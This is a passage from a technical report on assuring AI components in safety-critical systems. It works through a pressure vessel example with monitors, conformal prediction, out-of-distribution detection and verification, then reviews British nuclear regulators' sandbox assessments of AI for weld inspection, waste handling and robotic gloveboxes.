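If the vessel still has its safety loop, each error that gets through the monitor places a demand on the loop. Goteti assumed one demand in ten years, and the AI with a fully independent monitor would cause demands at about the same rate. With 5 per cent shared failures, it would cause more than four a year. The same calculation that gave one fatal explosion in 100,000 years would then give one in about 2,200 years.

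The backup controller matters as much as the monitor, because switching to a backup that has failed unnoticed does not help. Even with a fully independent monitor, a backup that fails on 5 per cent of demands would let about 0.0005 errors an hour lead to harm. Goteti's ordinary valve has the same probability of failure on demand (PFD) when tested yearly, so engineers should test a rarely used backup as regularly as a shutdown valve.

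Engineers will find it difficult to measure how many failures the AI and its monitor share. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one genuine error in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 such errors without a miss. At one error every 100 hours, this would take 34 years. They can get results faster by introducing errors on purpose, but if they only overwrite the network's command with a wrong value while all the sensors work, this tests only whether the monitor catches independent errors. They also have to freeze the sensor reading, corrupt the shared data or overload the shared computer, and see whether the AI and the monitor fail together.

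### What a monitor can measure

These designs all need a safe range defined in quantities that the simple component can measure, such as pressure. A monitor can apply its limits correctly and still miss a dangerous hot spot between two temperature sensors. Rueß and Burton list uncertainty about the safe range among the problems of AI in open environments, where the range depends on things like the position and speed of every nearby vehicle.

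Perception is the hardest case because a conventional monitor has no simple rule for checking an AI's report that a camera image shows nobody, whereas it can easily check whether a valve opening is below 60 per cent. Flehmig and colleagues note that conventional controllers may be unable to process images reliably. Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving.

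Designers can sometimes replace a recognition task with an easier detection task. A laser scanner does not need to recognise a person if the robot stops for any object within three metres. The robot will then also stop for a cardboard box, which may be acceptable in a factory. The same approach causes more trouble on a road. Rueß and Burton mention that manhole covers can produce false radar reflections, and a car that brakes hard in response to one of these reflections may cause a collision.

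### When stopping is dangerous

Emergency braking also shows that the safe action can do harm if it comes at the wrong time. In industry, a robot that stops halfway through a task may leave a heavy load hanging over a walkway, and a reactor that loses its cooling flow can overheat. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) says engineers should define and approve how a robot ends each action when it loses permission to continue. Existing rules, such as those that set a valve's position when it loses power, may already cover some cases, but engineers have to check which.

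Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random points in a task, comparing what the robot does with the approved plan, and recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator. The same test would work well for a backup switch. A handover that is safe when the arm is empty and stationary may be unsafe when the arm is moving a load at full speed, and testing only the first case would not reveal this.

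### False trips and bypassed monitors

A cautious monitor will sometimes reject safe commands. Suppose the monitor checks the AI once a second and wrongly rejects one safe command in 100,000. This would cause a false trip about every 28 hours. In 1,000 hours, operators would see 36 false trips and ten genuine ones, so they would have some reason to regard the monitor as a nuisance.

Winther and Fredriksen treat unnecessary trips as a reliability problem and leave human-AI interaction out of their analysis. Fraunhofer IKS treats them as a loss of productivity. But unnecessary trips become a safety problem if operators start to bypass the monitor. If the monitor is off 10 per cent of the time, about 0.001 dangerous errors an hour get through, 100 times the rate with a fully independent monitor that is always on.

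Engineers can widen the safe range to reduce false trips, but the monitor will act later, and the backup may not have enough time to respond. If no setting gives both enough time and a tolerable number of trips, the AI is unsuited to the task or needs to make fewer errors. Until then, engineers can require authorisation for every bypass and return the plant to conventional control while the monitor is off.

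## Mitigations in the AI component itself

Engineers can also make the AI component err less often or establish more precisely when it will err. Better accuracy alone is not enough for a model to reach the higher SILs. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) considers it essentially impossible to close the gap between typical error rates and the most demanding safety targets through statistical learning alone. The vessel's model has an easier target of one miss in 500 dangerous pressure rises, but its developers still need evidence that it meets the target. Mitigation techniques differ mainly in how much of that evidence they provide.

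### A simpler model

Suppose training on past upsets produces a rule with only two inputs, the pressure p in bar and its rate of rise r in bar per minute. The rule closes the valve if p + 3r exceeds 3.75. In effect, it estimates the pressure three minutes ahead. If the pressure is 3.4 bar and rising by 0.15 bar a minute, the estimate is 3.85 bar and the valve closes.

A reviewer can find the rule's weakness with a calculator. If the pressure is 3.4 bar and rising by 0.05 bar a minute, the estimate for three minutes later is 3.55 bar and the valve stays open. But if the rate doubles every minute, as it might in a runaway reaction, the pressure reaches about 3.9 bar in that time. Engineers would probably discover such a weakness in a deep network only if they tested it on that kind of reaction.

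*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) reports that interviewed experts recommended simple, inherently interpretable models wherever possible. An interpretable model can still be wrong, and no short formula over pixel values will find a person in a camera image. For sensor readings such as pressure, however, developers can test a simple model and a neural network on the same data. If the network does not detect more of the dangerous pressure rises, there is no reason to accept its opacity.

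### Operating conditions and data

Test results apply only to the conditions the tests covered, so engineers should write down the intended operating conditions before anyone collects data. For the vessel, these include the feedstocks, the sensor types, the range of inflows, and phases such as start-up. IET advises against writing the specification around existing data. Engineers should derive the requirements from the hazards, then use the requirements to decide which data to collect.

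*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic sign detector for European cars to show three ways gaps arise. A Chinese sign is outside the intended operating conditions. A rare European sign is within them, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it. The detector may also fail to learn another sign because developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Documenting the operating conditions addresses the first gap and data requirements address the second, but only testing will reveal the third.

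The data also have to include faults elsewhere in the system, such as a stuck pressure sensor. Routine data cleaning can remove the dangerous pressure rises, because they are outliers in the vessel's records. IET warns that deleting outliers may eliminate rare cases.

Engineers cannot establish coverage by counting combinations of inputs. If the vessel's model reads four measurements once a minute for ten minutes, and each reading is divided into five bands, there are 5⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁸. The National Academies describe the same difficulty with cameras and lidar, where every input is far from every other. Engineers must therefore select scenarios, and they cannot use the data requirements to show that their selection is complete.

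### Frozen models and controlled updates

The IET considers learning in service inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards, because those standards require every change to be assessed for its impact and the system to be verified again before it returns to operation. Engineers therefore freeze the model's weights and treat each retrained version as a new model.

Version control has to cover the software library, the processor and the code that prepares the sensor readings, as well as the weights. Even when the weights are frozen, rounding and the order of calculations can slightly change a network's output, and near a threshold a slight change could decide whether a valve closes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which software tools try to prove properties of neural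 networks. The organisers fixed the software version and the platform that ran the networks because of these small differences in output.

Engineers should also compare an updated model with its predecessor case by case. Suppose the old model missed three of 1,500 simulated pressure rises and the new one misses two. The total has improved, but if the old model caught the two rises that the new one misses, the update has introduced two new errors. Freezing a model keeps the tested version in use but does not make it more accurate.

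### Uncertainty estimates

Many classifiers give each answer a score that looks like its probability of being right, such as 0.97 for "person". Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a network can give a wrong answer with a high score, so engineers cannot use raw scores to detect failures.

Conformal prediction instead measures the model's errors on separate data and uses them to put a range around each new prediction. For a model that forecasts the vessel's pressure five minutes ahead, the procedure is:

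1. Train the model and freeze it.
2. Collect n calibration examples that played no part in training.
3. For each example, record the size of the error, |actual pressure − forecast|.
4. Choose α, the share of ranges that may be wrong. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this error q.
5. For each new input, report the range from forecast − q to forecast + q.

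With 999 examples and an α of 0.01, k is 990. If the 990th error is 0.12 bar, a forecast of 3.60 bar becomes a range of 3.48 to 3.72 bar, and the valve can stay open. A forecast of 3.65 bar becomes a range of 3.53 to 3.77 bar, which includes 3.75 bar, so a cautious design closes the valve.

The method guarantees that

P(forecast − q ≤ actual pressure ≤ forecast + q) ≥ 1 − α

If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 errors. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore at least k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This proof does not depend on how the model works, so it applies to an opaque network as well as to a linear model.

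For image classifiers, the range becomes a set of labels. The National Academies show three photographs of a fox squirrel, each with a 99 per cent prediction set that contains the right label.

However, the guarantee is an average over all inputs. If one input in 100 comes from a dangerous pressure rise, the range could be wrong for every dangerous rise and still be right 99 per cent of the time. To get a guarantee for dangerous rises, engineers have to calibrate on dangerous rises alone. They need at least 499 such rises for an α of 0.002, which matches the vessel's allowance. As with testing, the rises would have to come from a simulator, and the guarantee would apply only to the simulator's rises.

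Distribution shift breaks the assumption that old and new examples come from the same source. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and a new feedstock doubles their spread. A margin of 0.12 bar that used to cover 99 per cent of outcomes now covers about 80 per cent, but the model still outputs the same margin. The National Academies therefore say that engineers must calibrate uncertainty to the conditions after deployment, which is easier when the true answer soon becomes known, as the vessel's pressure does five minutes after each forecast.

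### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution inputs) and passes control to a backup. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 22 such detectors in *ICONIC-444*, using pictures from a prototype industrial sorting machine. They trained networks to classify particular foods, such as almonds or types of wheat. They then added pictures of other foods and of non-food objects, such as glass and stones, and measured how many of these the detectors missed.

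The table compares the best detector, GRAM, which uses patterns inside the network, with a basic detector that uses only the network's highest score. The figures are averages over four sorting tasks and two types of network.

| Detector | Unfamiliar items | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | Other foods | 36% | 55% |
| GRAM | Non-food objects | 20% | 37% |
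| Highest score | Other foods | 69% | 88% |
| Highest score | Non-food objects | 61% | 82% |

GRAM caught practically all photographs that had nothing to do with sorting, such as landscapes. But it missed some objects that would be obvious to a person. In the almond task, at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, it missed 91 per cent of wood pellets and 58 per cent of cigarette butts. Larger networks offered no clear advantage.

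If safety depended on the detector catching every unfamiliar item, GRAM would miss too many of both other foods and non-food objects to reach even SIL 1, which allows failure on at most 10 per cent of demands. False alarms are also a problem, because a detector that checks once a second and wrongly flags 1 per cent of familiar inputs raises 36 an hour.

A detector's miss rate is only one factor in the PFD of the whole function, because most demands may be familiar and the model may handle some unfamiliar ones correctly. Suppose 1 per cent of the vessel's dangerous rises are unfamiliar and the model misses half of those. They contribute 0.005 to the PFD. A detector that misses 36 per cent of unfamiliar rises would reduce this to 0.0018, just within the allowance of 0.002, provided it is no worse at flagging the rises that the model gets wrong. But if 10 per cent of dangerous rises are unfamiliar,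 the contribution is 0.018 even with the detector, and the loop cannot reach SIL 2.

Published scores can make detectors look better than they are at low false-alarm rates. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. GRAM's AUROC for non-food objects was 94 per cent, but it missed a fifth of them when 5 per cent of familiar inputs triggered false alarms. *RAPT* (2026) found a similar gap in tests on simulated humanoid robots. Several earlier methods with reasonable overall scores struggled to detect problems when only 0.5 per cent of normal runs could trigger an alarm. The paper's new method had a detection rate 34 percentage points higher than the best of them.

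Even the names of the measures can mislead. Krumpl and colleagues call familiar items positive, so their "false positive rate" is the share of unfamiliar items the detector misses. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on AI trained by trial and error, the same term means the false alarm rate. An engineer who confuses the two could put a false alarm rate into a PFD calculation.

Conformal calibration can guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate of a detector for unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Runtime Adaptation with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) applies it to predictions of how obstacles such as pedestrians will move. The detector raises an alarm when the disagreement among several networks exceeds a threshold, which is calibrated on familiar data. The same data cannot be used to limit the miss rate, because that rate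 depends on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has collected.

Whether an input is familiar does not reliably indicate whether it is safe, so Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a detector by how many wrong predictions it catches. For the vessel, the relevant figure would be the share of dangerous rises missed by the AI component that the detector flags in time for the backup to act.

### Proofs about small networks

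Formal verification could prove, for example, that the vessel's model closes the valve at every pressure from 3.75 to 5 bar.

α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, first calculates limits on the value that each part of the network can take over the whole input range, and carries these limits forward to the output. If even the least favourable output closes the valve, the proof is complete. If the limits are too loose to determine this, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each. Every further split can double the number of cases, which is why large networks are difficult to verify.

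The competition's tasks give an idea of the sizes that researchers now attempt:

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable within a region |
| Aircraft component wear | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimates of remaining life behave sensibly, for example by staying in an expected range |
| Small image classifiers (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes do not alter the answer |
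| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not alter the answer |

Tools can run out of time, so a task's inclusion in the competition does not mean that any tool completed the proof. The organisers also let the designers of the vision transformer task shrink its networks to make verification feasible. The National Academies judged in 2025 that verification was orders of magnitude behind current perception models, and that existing methods could not provide meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the very large models behind chatbots.

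The property being proved matters as much as the size. In the vision transformer task, tools must prove that the answer stays the same when every colour value in a picture changes by up to 1/255 of its full range. This change is far too small to represent fog, darkness or a person half hidden by a machine. The National Academies point out that simple image perturbations often cannot describe real shifts such as a change in the weather.

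A stable answer can still be wrong. The two networks in the task classify only about 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. Each proof covers only one picture and its near copies, so 100 proofs guarantee nothing about the next picture.

The aircraft wear task is closer to what a safety engineer needs, because some of its properties concern what the output should be. For the vessel, a comparable property would be that raising the pressure never makes the model less likely to close the valve. Engineers can state this without defining every dangerous trend, and a failed proof may produce a counterexample for them to examine. A proof normally assumes exact arithmetic, but the installed computer rounds its results, so engineers should leave a margin around the threshold.

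### Explanations in development and certification

Explainable AI (XAI) methods indicate why a model gave a particular output. Some highlight the pixels or readings that most influenced the output. Others describe what would have changed the output, such as a lower inflow. IET retells an anecdote about a model that was supposed to recognise fish but had learned to detect the fingers holding them. A highlighted image could expose this mistake, and developers could then add pictures of fish without hands to the training data.

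Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024 to find out whether such methods help with certification. All the experts lived in or came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and had experience with both AI and certification. The researchers asked how the experts used XAI, where it had succeeded or failed, and whether anyone could measure explainability well enough to assess it. They also asked whether XAI should be part of certification, and what it would need to achieve.

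The experts agreed that transparency mattered, and several had used XAI successfully during development. One found errors in an image application, and another found bias in a text application. Others described projects that failed because users could not understand the explanations. Two reported poor results with time-series data, which a process plant's sensors produce.

They were more doubtful about certification. Almost all thought that explainability could not truly be measured, or at least not without user studies. Fresz and colleagues summarised the impact that each expert expected XAI to have on certification:

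| Expected impact | Experts |
|---|---|
| Low | 3 |
| Low to medium | 3 |
| Medium | 8 |
| Medium to high | 1 |

Most regarded XAI as a helpful addition to testing and other evidence, but one considered it relevant only if it came with guarantees. Two raised a difficulty for certifiers, who check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but normally assume the evidence is correct. An XAI method can produce a false explanation without anyone intending to deceive, and two methods can explain the same output differently. A certifier who accepts such evidence would need to know how the method produced it.

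The interviews are useful for the reasons participants gave, but the counts don't show how common each view is in the profession, because Fresz and colleagues recruited people from their own networks. Their claim that more interviews would have had no additional effect is stronger than this sample supports. Still, none of the participants predicted a high impact, even though many of them research XAI and would be expected to favour it.

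### Watching for drift

Hodge and colleagues define covariate shift, a common form of distribution shift, as a change in the inputs while the right answer for each input stays the same. Causes can include worn sensor mountings, heavier rain than the designers expected, and a software module that supplies Celsius readings to a system expecting Fahrenheit. Engineers can look for covariate shift by comparing recent inputs with the training data. But if a new catalyst makes the same readings lead to a faster reaction, the inputs may look normal even though the right answers have changed, so engineers have to compare the model's predictions with what happened.

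Engineers can easily check the forecasts by counting how often the measured value falls outside the conformal range. With an α of 0.01, this should happen for about one forecast in 100. If the new feedstock reduces coverage to 80 per cent, it will happen for about ten of the next 50 forecasts, instead of none or one. At one forecast every five minutes, engineers could notice the change in just over four hours.

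This check works because ordinary forecasts are frequent. Dangerous pressure rises are too rare for a similar check, so drift monitoring can show that conditions have changed but rarely measures the effect on the PFD.

Hodge and colleagues call for an update strategy that sets out what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess the impact and how to correct the problem. IET allows correction factors for drift that engineers foresaw, such as seasonal changes. For unforeseen drift, it requires retraining, new verification and an updated safety case before the system returns to operation.

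### A better technology class or a lower error rate

The technology classes in TR 5469 depend on whether engineers have methods to assure a component, so a measure that only makes errors rarer does not change its class. By that test, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Possible effect on the technology class |
|---|---|
| Simpler model | Can reach class I if existing standards cover its whole development, and otherwise makes class II easier to reach |
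| Formal verification | Can help a small network reach class II if the proved property is one that safety requires |
| Conformal prediction | Can help reach class II if the calibration data represent real dangerous demands |
| Data requirements and frozen models | Needed for class II, but not sufficient |
| Drift monitoring | Helps keep a class II case valid after installation |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | None at the miss rates that Krumpl and colleagues measured, though it can lower the error rate |
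| Explanations | None by themselves, though they can help developers find errors |

This ranking is an inference from the class definitions, and the result for a real component depends on its task. The vessel's forecasting model has few inputs, and engineers soon learn whether each forecast was right, so a combination of these measures might bring it into class II. A deep network that must recognise people in any weather has neither advantage, so it would probably remain in class III, even though data requirements, a detector and explanations could make it err less often. Fewer errors would still help at usage level C, where each error avoided may mean one less demand on the safety function.

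## How the nuclear sector has judged it

British nuclear regulators and site operators have twice examined proposed uses of AI together, in a 2023 pilot and in a project that ended in March 2026. Their reports show how people responsible for high-hazard sites treat direct and indirect roles for AI, but contain very little operating experience. In April 2024 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) stated that nobody in Britain's civil nuclear sector had yet used AI to deliver critical safety or security functions.

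British nuclear regulation mostly sets goals and leaves operators to decide how to meet them. Operators must show that they have reduced risks to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which includes comparing their design with the alternatives. This approach does not rule out AI in advance, but an operator may have to explain why a simpler technology would not do the job.

### The 2026 sandbox

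In a regulatory sandbox, operators and regulators examine a proposal together before anyone applies to use it. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes one that lasted seven months. More than 20 people from ten organisations took part, according to ONR's announcement of the report.

Participants met online for two-hour and half-day workshops, then spent a day in person on each type of use. They drafted parts of a mock assurance case, which is like a safety case but also covers security and the environment. It had three main claims:

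1. The requirements for the system are sufficiently defined.
2. The system meets them at the start.
3. The system will go on meeting them.

The project covered only frozen, single-task models trained on labelled images. Participants thought these were easier to check than other kinds of AI. A person can look at an image of a weld and see whether the model found the defect, but there is no such simple check for a general-purpose generative model.

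ONR counts four industry examples but describes three distinct concepts, one for inspecting welds and two for handling radioactive waste. It reports the findings for all of them together, so readers often cannot tell which proposal prompted a particular concern. ONR states that the report is not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team will assess any real application.

### Reading images of welds

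Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB, the company behind the Hinkley Point C power station, are considering AI that reads radiographs, which are images of the inside of a weld. Human radiographers now examine these images for defects such as pores and unfused metal. If they miss a serious defect, radioactive material could leak.

In the proposal, one AI component looks for defects and a second classifies them as "actionable" or "acceptable". In one part of ONR's summary, a qualified radiographer then reviews every film with an actionable defect and periodically checks films that the AI has cleared. In another part, the radiographer only samples the AI's decisions. Under either arrangement, no person examines most of the cleared films.

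The AI controls nothing in the running plant, so level C in TR 5469 seems the closest fit. A missed defect makes a leak more likely but does not stop the plant's protective systems from responding to one.

The developers aim to detect 90 per cent of actionable defects with 95 per cent confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. They could demonstrate this with only 29 representative defects if the AI found them all. If the target applies to both components together, and their errors are independent, each component would need to be right about 95 per cent of the time. If each were right 90 per cent of the time, the pair would catch only 81 per cent of defects.

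Sampling the cleared films would do little to catch individual misses. If 1,000 films include 20 with actionable defects, an AI that meets the target wrongly passes two of them. A radiographer who checks one cleared film in 20 has a 5 per cent chance of seeing each of those two. Sampling is more useful for noticing that the AI has become worse, although with so few defects that could take a long time.

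Human inspectors also miss defects, and participants in the 2023 pilot put their detection rate for a comparable task at around 90 per cent. The AI could match current practice on average and still be riskier in one respect, because it would tend to miss the same kind of defect in every weld, while two radiographers are less likely to miss the same kind.

Participants also discussed how to balance false alarms, which cause extra work, against missed defects, which create a safety risk that the operator has to control by other means. The developers trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so their tests can measure how many defects the models miss but not how often they would flag a sound weld. Most production welds are sound, so even a modest false alarm rate could produce more false alarms than genuine findings.

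Careful manufacturing also leaves few real defects to learn from. ONR suggests deciding early whether data from other applications, or artificial data, would be appropriate. Obtaining the 29 test defects is harder than it may seem, because artificial defects count as evidence only if they resemble real ones.

### Handling radioactive waste

Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services are considering AI for two waste tasks. In the first, a camera films drops of radioactive sludge, and the AI measures how they change shape to estimate how runny the sludge is. The AI then advises an operator how far to fill a storage skip. Qualified staff make the final decision, so the AI's role is indirect.

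The preliminary target is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. A model that characterises 90 per cent of drops correctly would do this in 97 per cent of sets if its errors were independent. But drops in a set probably share the same sludge and lighting, so a model that gets one wrong is more likely to get the others wrong. The developers had not yet built the training data set, but would probably do so on a test rig by dropping materials with known properties.

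The protection staff provide depends on what else they can consult. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, notes that operators can usually verify information by other means, but that the range of advice a system might give and the reasons for it are much harder to understand. Staff who have another measurement of the sludge can catch a wrong estimate, but their approval adds little if the AI supplies the only one.

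The second task is to separate intermediate-level waste from less radioactive items. People now identify the items by eye and check them with a gamma detector, and ONR reports that this process puts no waste in the wrong category. The AI would replace the visual step to increase throughput. It currently detects about 80 per cent of the items it should, but the operators want to continue making no errors.

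The design relies on the gamma detector, which contains no AI, to verify the items the AI picks out. This protects against items picked out by mistake, but not against items the AI overlooks, unless the detector also scans the waste left behind. With an 80 per cent detection rate, the AI would overlook 20 of every 100 items. ONR's summary does not say whether the detector would scan them, and this matters more to safety than any likely improvement in the model. If the detector scans everything and can recognise the items by their radiation, the AI's misses cause only delay. If it scans only what the AI selects, the AI's selections determine which items receive the safety check.

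Under ONR's findings, an operator could start such a system with strict controls, count its false alarms and misses, and relax the controls that prove unnecessary. The operator has to plan for this from the outset, because a plant without room for a second detector cannot easily add one later.

For all the examples, ONR identified "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approach would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework. Whether a real system would meet the requirements depends on its detailed design, where the operator uses it, and how much assurance the design includes. In some examples, other steps in the workflow already limited the consequences of an AI failure, but this finding does not extend to a design that removes those steps.

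### A robot in a glovebox

In one application in the 2023 pilot, AI could cause harm much more directly. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes a glovebox, a sealed enclosure in which technicians process highly radioactive material by hand. Robot arms would take over the work to reduce human exposure. The main hazards were a leak into the environment and harm to the operator.

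Participants considered two ways of operating the arms. In one, a person controls the arms remotely while the AI pushes back through the controls to prevent a collision. In the other, the AI moves the arms and a person supervises.

They said the main engineering change for autonomous operation would be to replace the glovebox with a containment that could withstand any force the arms could exert in a fault. They also discussed weaker arms and layouts in which the arms could not hit the containment. Conventional systems could confirm each movement step by step. If the AI failed, the system would enter a safe state and give the operator enough time to decide what to do next.

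With these measures, an AI that controls the arms can have an indirect role in preventing leaks, provided the containment is strong enough to withstand the AI's worst movement. If a human controls the arms but an ordinary glovebox depends on the AI's feedback to prevent a damaging collision, the AI performs a safety function, even though this arrangement sounds more cautious. The amount of control an AI has is therefore a poor guide to whether its role is direct.

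But a strong wall does not protect against every hazard. In an early workshop, participants asked whether the robot could change the form of the material or introduce a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons and can make a chain reaction more likely. An analyst would have to assess that hazard separately, and the AI might have a direct role in it.

### From advising to deciding

The pilot's other application was AI to help decide which plant structures to inspect for defects. As an adviser, it would recommend extra inspections. As a "supervisor", it could also decide that an inspection was unnecessary, and nobody would carry it out. Skipping it could free inspectors for more useful work or spare them radiation exposure.

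Participants compared several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who decides |
|---|---|
| No AI | A panel, using the inspection results |
| AI as an input | The same panel, which also sees the AI's output |
| AI bypasses the panel | The AI, though people can review its decisions |
| Continuous monitoring | The AI, without review |

The same AI model could be used in any arrangement, but the effects of its errors depend heavily on which one. An adviser that wrongly recommends an inspection wastes time, but if an AI wrongly cancels an inspection without review, a growing crack may go unnoticed.

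ONR and the Environment Agency advised operators to move through such stages gradually, starting with an advisory role and with equipment of no safety significance. This approach, which they called phased deployment, lets staff learn how the AI behaves while its mistakes are still harmless.

This experience does not automatically justify moving to the next stage. The pilot's advice is to assume that existing training data are inadequate when a model moves to a new phase, unless someone shows otherwise. Evidence may also accumulate slowly. A plant that finds three serious defects a year would take about ten years to collect the 29 needed to demonstrate even a 90 per cent detection rate. A good record in an advisory role also includes mistakes that people caught but an autonomous system would have acted on.

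Phasing can also change how people behave. Participants wanted users to begin with "a spirit of distrust", but they also expected that operators might eventually have to justify overruling the AI. Having to explain every disagreement gives an engineer a reason to agree with it. The 2026 report addresses this problem by asking operators to consider how long-term reliance on AI affects skills and safety culture, particularly where people keep the final decision or must take over when the AI is unavailable.

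### Assuming that the AI fails

The pilot report suggests it may be prudent to treat an AI component as a black box. Where the consequences could be significant, it tells users to set the component's probability of failure to 1, which means assuming that it has failed. Engineers would then design the rest of the system to cope with that failure.

For a component that acts on demand, this means giving it no credit, as with the pressure vessel's alarm. The rule is less complete for a component that acts continuously, such as the robot arm. It requires engineers to expect a dangerous movement but does not specify how often. A force limiter that fails once in 1,000 uses could be adequate if the arm moves dangerously once a year but inadequate if it does so once an hour. A containment that withstands every movement is adequate however often the dangerous ones occur.

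Participants did not think anyone could yet make a numerical reliability claim for an AI component, and they worried that such numbers would encourage the wrong behaviour. In a separate workshop of the same pilot, however, operators and other industry representatives listed "generating numerical safety case claims at a high confidence" among possible uses of AI. Those claims are about the plant rather than the AI, but a plant figure calculated by AI is only as reliable as the AI, so anyone who doubts that AI reliability can yet be quantified has reason to be wary of them.

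Targets such as detecting 90 per cent of weld defects do not contradict the pilot's judgement either, because a detection rate describes performance on a set of tests, while a reliability claim covers every condition the system will meet. But that blanket judgement seems too strong for narrow tasks with modest targets, where representative tests may be enough.

### Grading by consequence and autonomy

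In 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators proposed a way to compare uses of AI. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) divides them by how serious a failure would be and how far the AI acts without people:

| Region | Effect of a failure on safety or security | AI's autonomy | What the regulators say about it |
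|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal or none | Informs or assists people | Operators may have more flexibility |
| 2 | Minimal or none | Acts with little or no human involvement | People may have less time to correct a fault |
| 3 | Could be significant | Informs or assists people | Someone must check outputs robustly before acting on them |
| 4 | Could be significant | Acts with little or no human involvement | The AI must work properly, or more robust systems must limit its failures |

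Their example for region 3 is AI that helps design or maintain safety systems, and their example for region 4 is AI that optimises control and protection algorithms. Unlike the usage levels in TR 5469, this scheme considers consequences, one of the features that Steimers and Bömer found missing from TR 5469.

It can still mislead someone who considers only the immediate result of a failure. The regulators describe AI that analyses maintenance data for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. Poorer maintenance could make the turbine trip more often, each trip could shut down the reactor, and each shutdown places a demand on the reactor's protection system. Someone who overlooked this effect might place the use in the lower regions, because the turbine is not a safety system. The same indirect effect puts the vessel's pressure adviser at level C.

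The regulators also give the example of control-room AI that helps reactor operators make decisions. No standard specifically covers this use, so they would expect the plant's owner to identify the standards that apply to control rooms, software and the classification of systems, then find the gaps in those standards when they are applied to AI. Conventional systems or further AI techniques could fill those gaps. The regulators point out that operators can memorise today's logic circuits and notice when one behaves wrongly, which they cannot do with a black box.

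The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and acceptance by one of the three regulators does not bind the other two.

### How far the sources agree on direct roles

These documents do not forbid AI in a safety function, but none describes a convincing way to let safety depend on an opaque component alone. The earliest, ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), was also by Adelard. It found that ONR's safety principles were strong enough to apply to AI, but that the guidance beneath them needed interpretation and new reasoning. It called the opacity of these systems a significant challenge and said methods for validating them were still under development.

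Five years later, Adelard explains the difficulty in more detail. ONR expects evidence of excellent practice at every stage of a computer-based safety system's development, and an independent assessment of the finished system. Opaque AI weakens both because developers have little settled good practice to follow and assessors can often do little more than test the trained model.

Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software, and describes some of the obstacles as effectively insurmountable "for all but the simplest applications". Engineers have no measured failure rate for most conventional software, so this conclusion is best read as a judgement about how much reliability they can justify. A small model with a few well-understood inputs may fall under the exception for simple applications.

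The sources differ more on what would make a direct role acceptable. In the 2023 pilot, ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as the primary argument for the most safety-significant structures, but saw a role for it in understanding safety margins. Participants thought continuously learning systems were unlikely to be justifiable for any safety operation. The three regulators expect some uses to be very hard to justify, but allow that verification methods may improve.

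Adelard also offers an argument based on ALARP. An operator might justify using AI despite its lower reliability if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable. The glovebox is a plausible candidate, because taking technicians away from the material has a clear safety benefit. The three regulators use a similar example. The argument suits the 2026 proposals less well, because the benefits ONR quantifies for them are financial, including about £20 million for weld inspection on a typical new plant and between £100 million and £500 million for the sludge system. An operator cannot offset a missed defect against a lower construction bill as it can against a lower radiation dose.

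International work adds little evidence so far. ONR drew on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab, an international sandbox whose first exercise on AI involved the British regulators, but ONR reports no findings from that exercise. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publication NR-T-1.26 introduces uses of AI in nuclear power and covers data, explainability and the human interface. ONR cites it when noting that few operational examples exist, particularly for safety-related functions. The IAEA was still preparing a further document on safety and security when ONR wrote its report.

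### How much the workshops can prove

These sources offer informed opinions, but they come from overlapping groups of people who have read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of sources suggests. ONR took part in or commissioned all the British work and co-wrote the 2024 paper. Adelard wrote the 2021 and 2026 studies, and it drafted the mock cases and led discussions in the 2023 pilot. Its 2026 study quotes the three regulators.

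The 2026 sandbox also tested the easier part of the question. ONR set out to move gradually from uses with low autonomy and low consequences towards the centre of the three regulators' scheme, and chose applications accordingly. Nobody proposed AI that decides when to shut down a reactor. The lack of a fundamental objection is therefore good evidence that British regulators will consider AI with other protection around it, but provides almost no evidence about AI inside a protection system.

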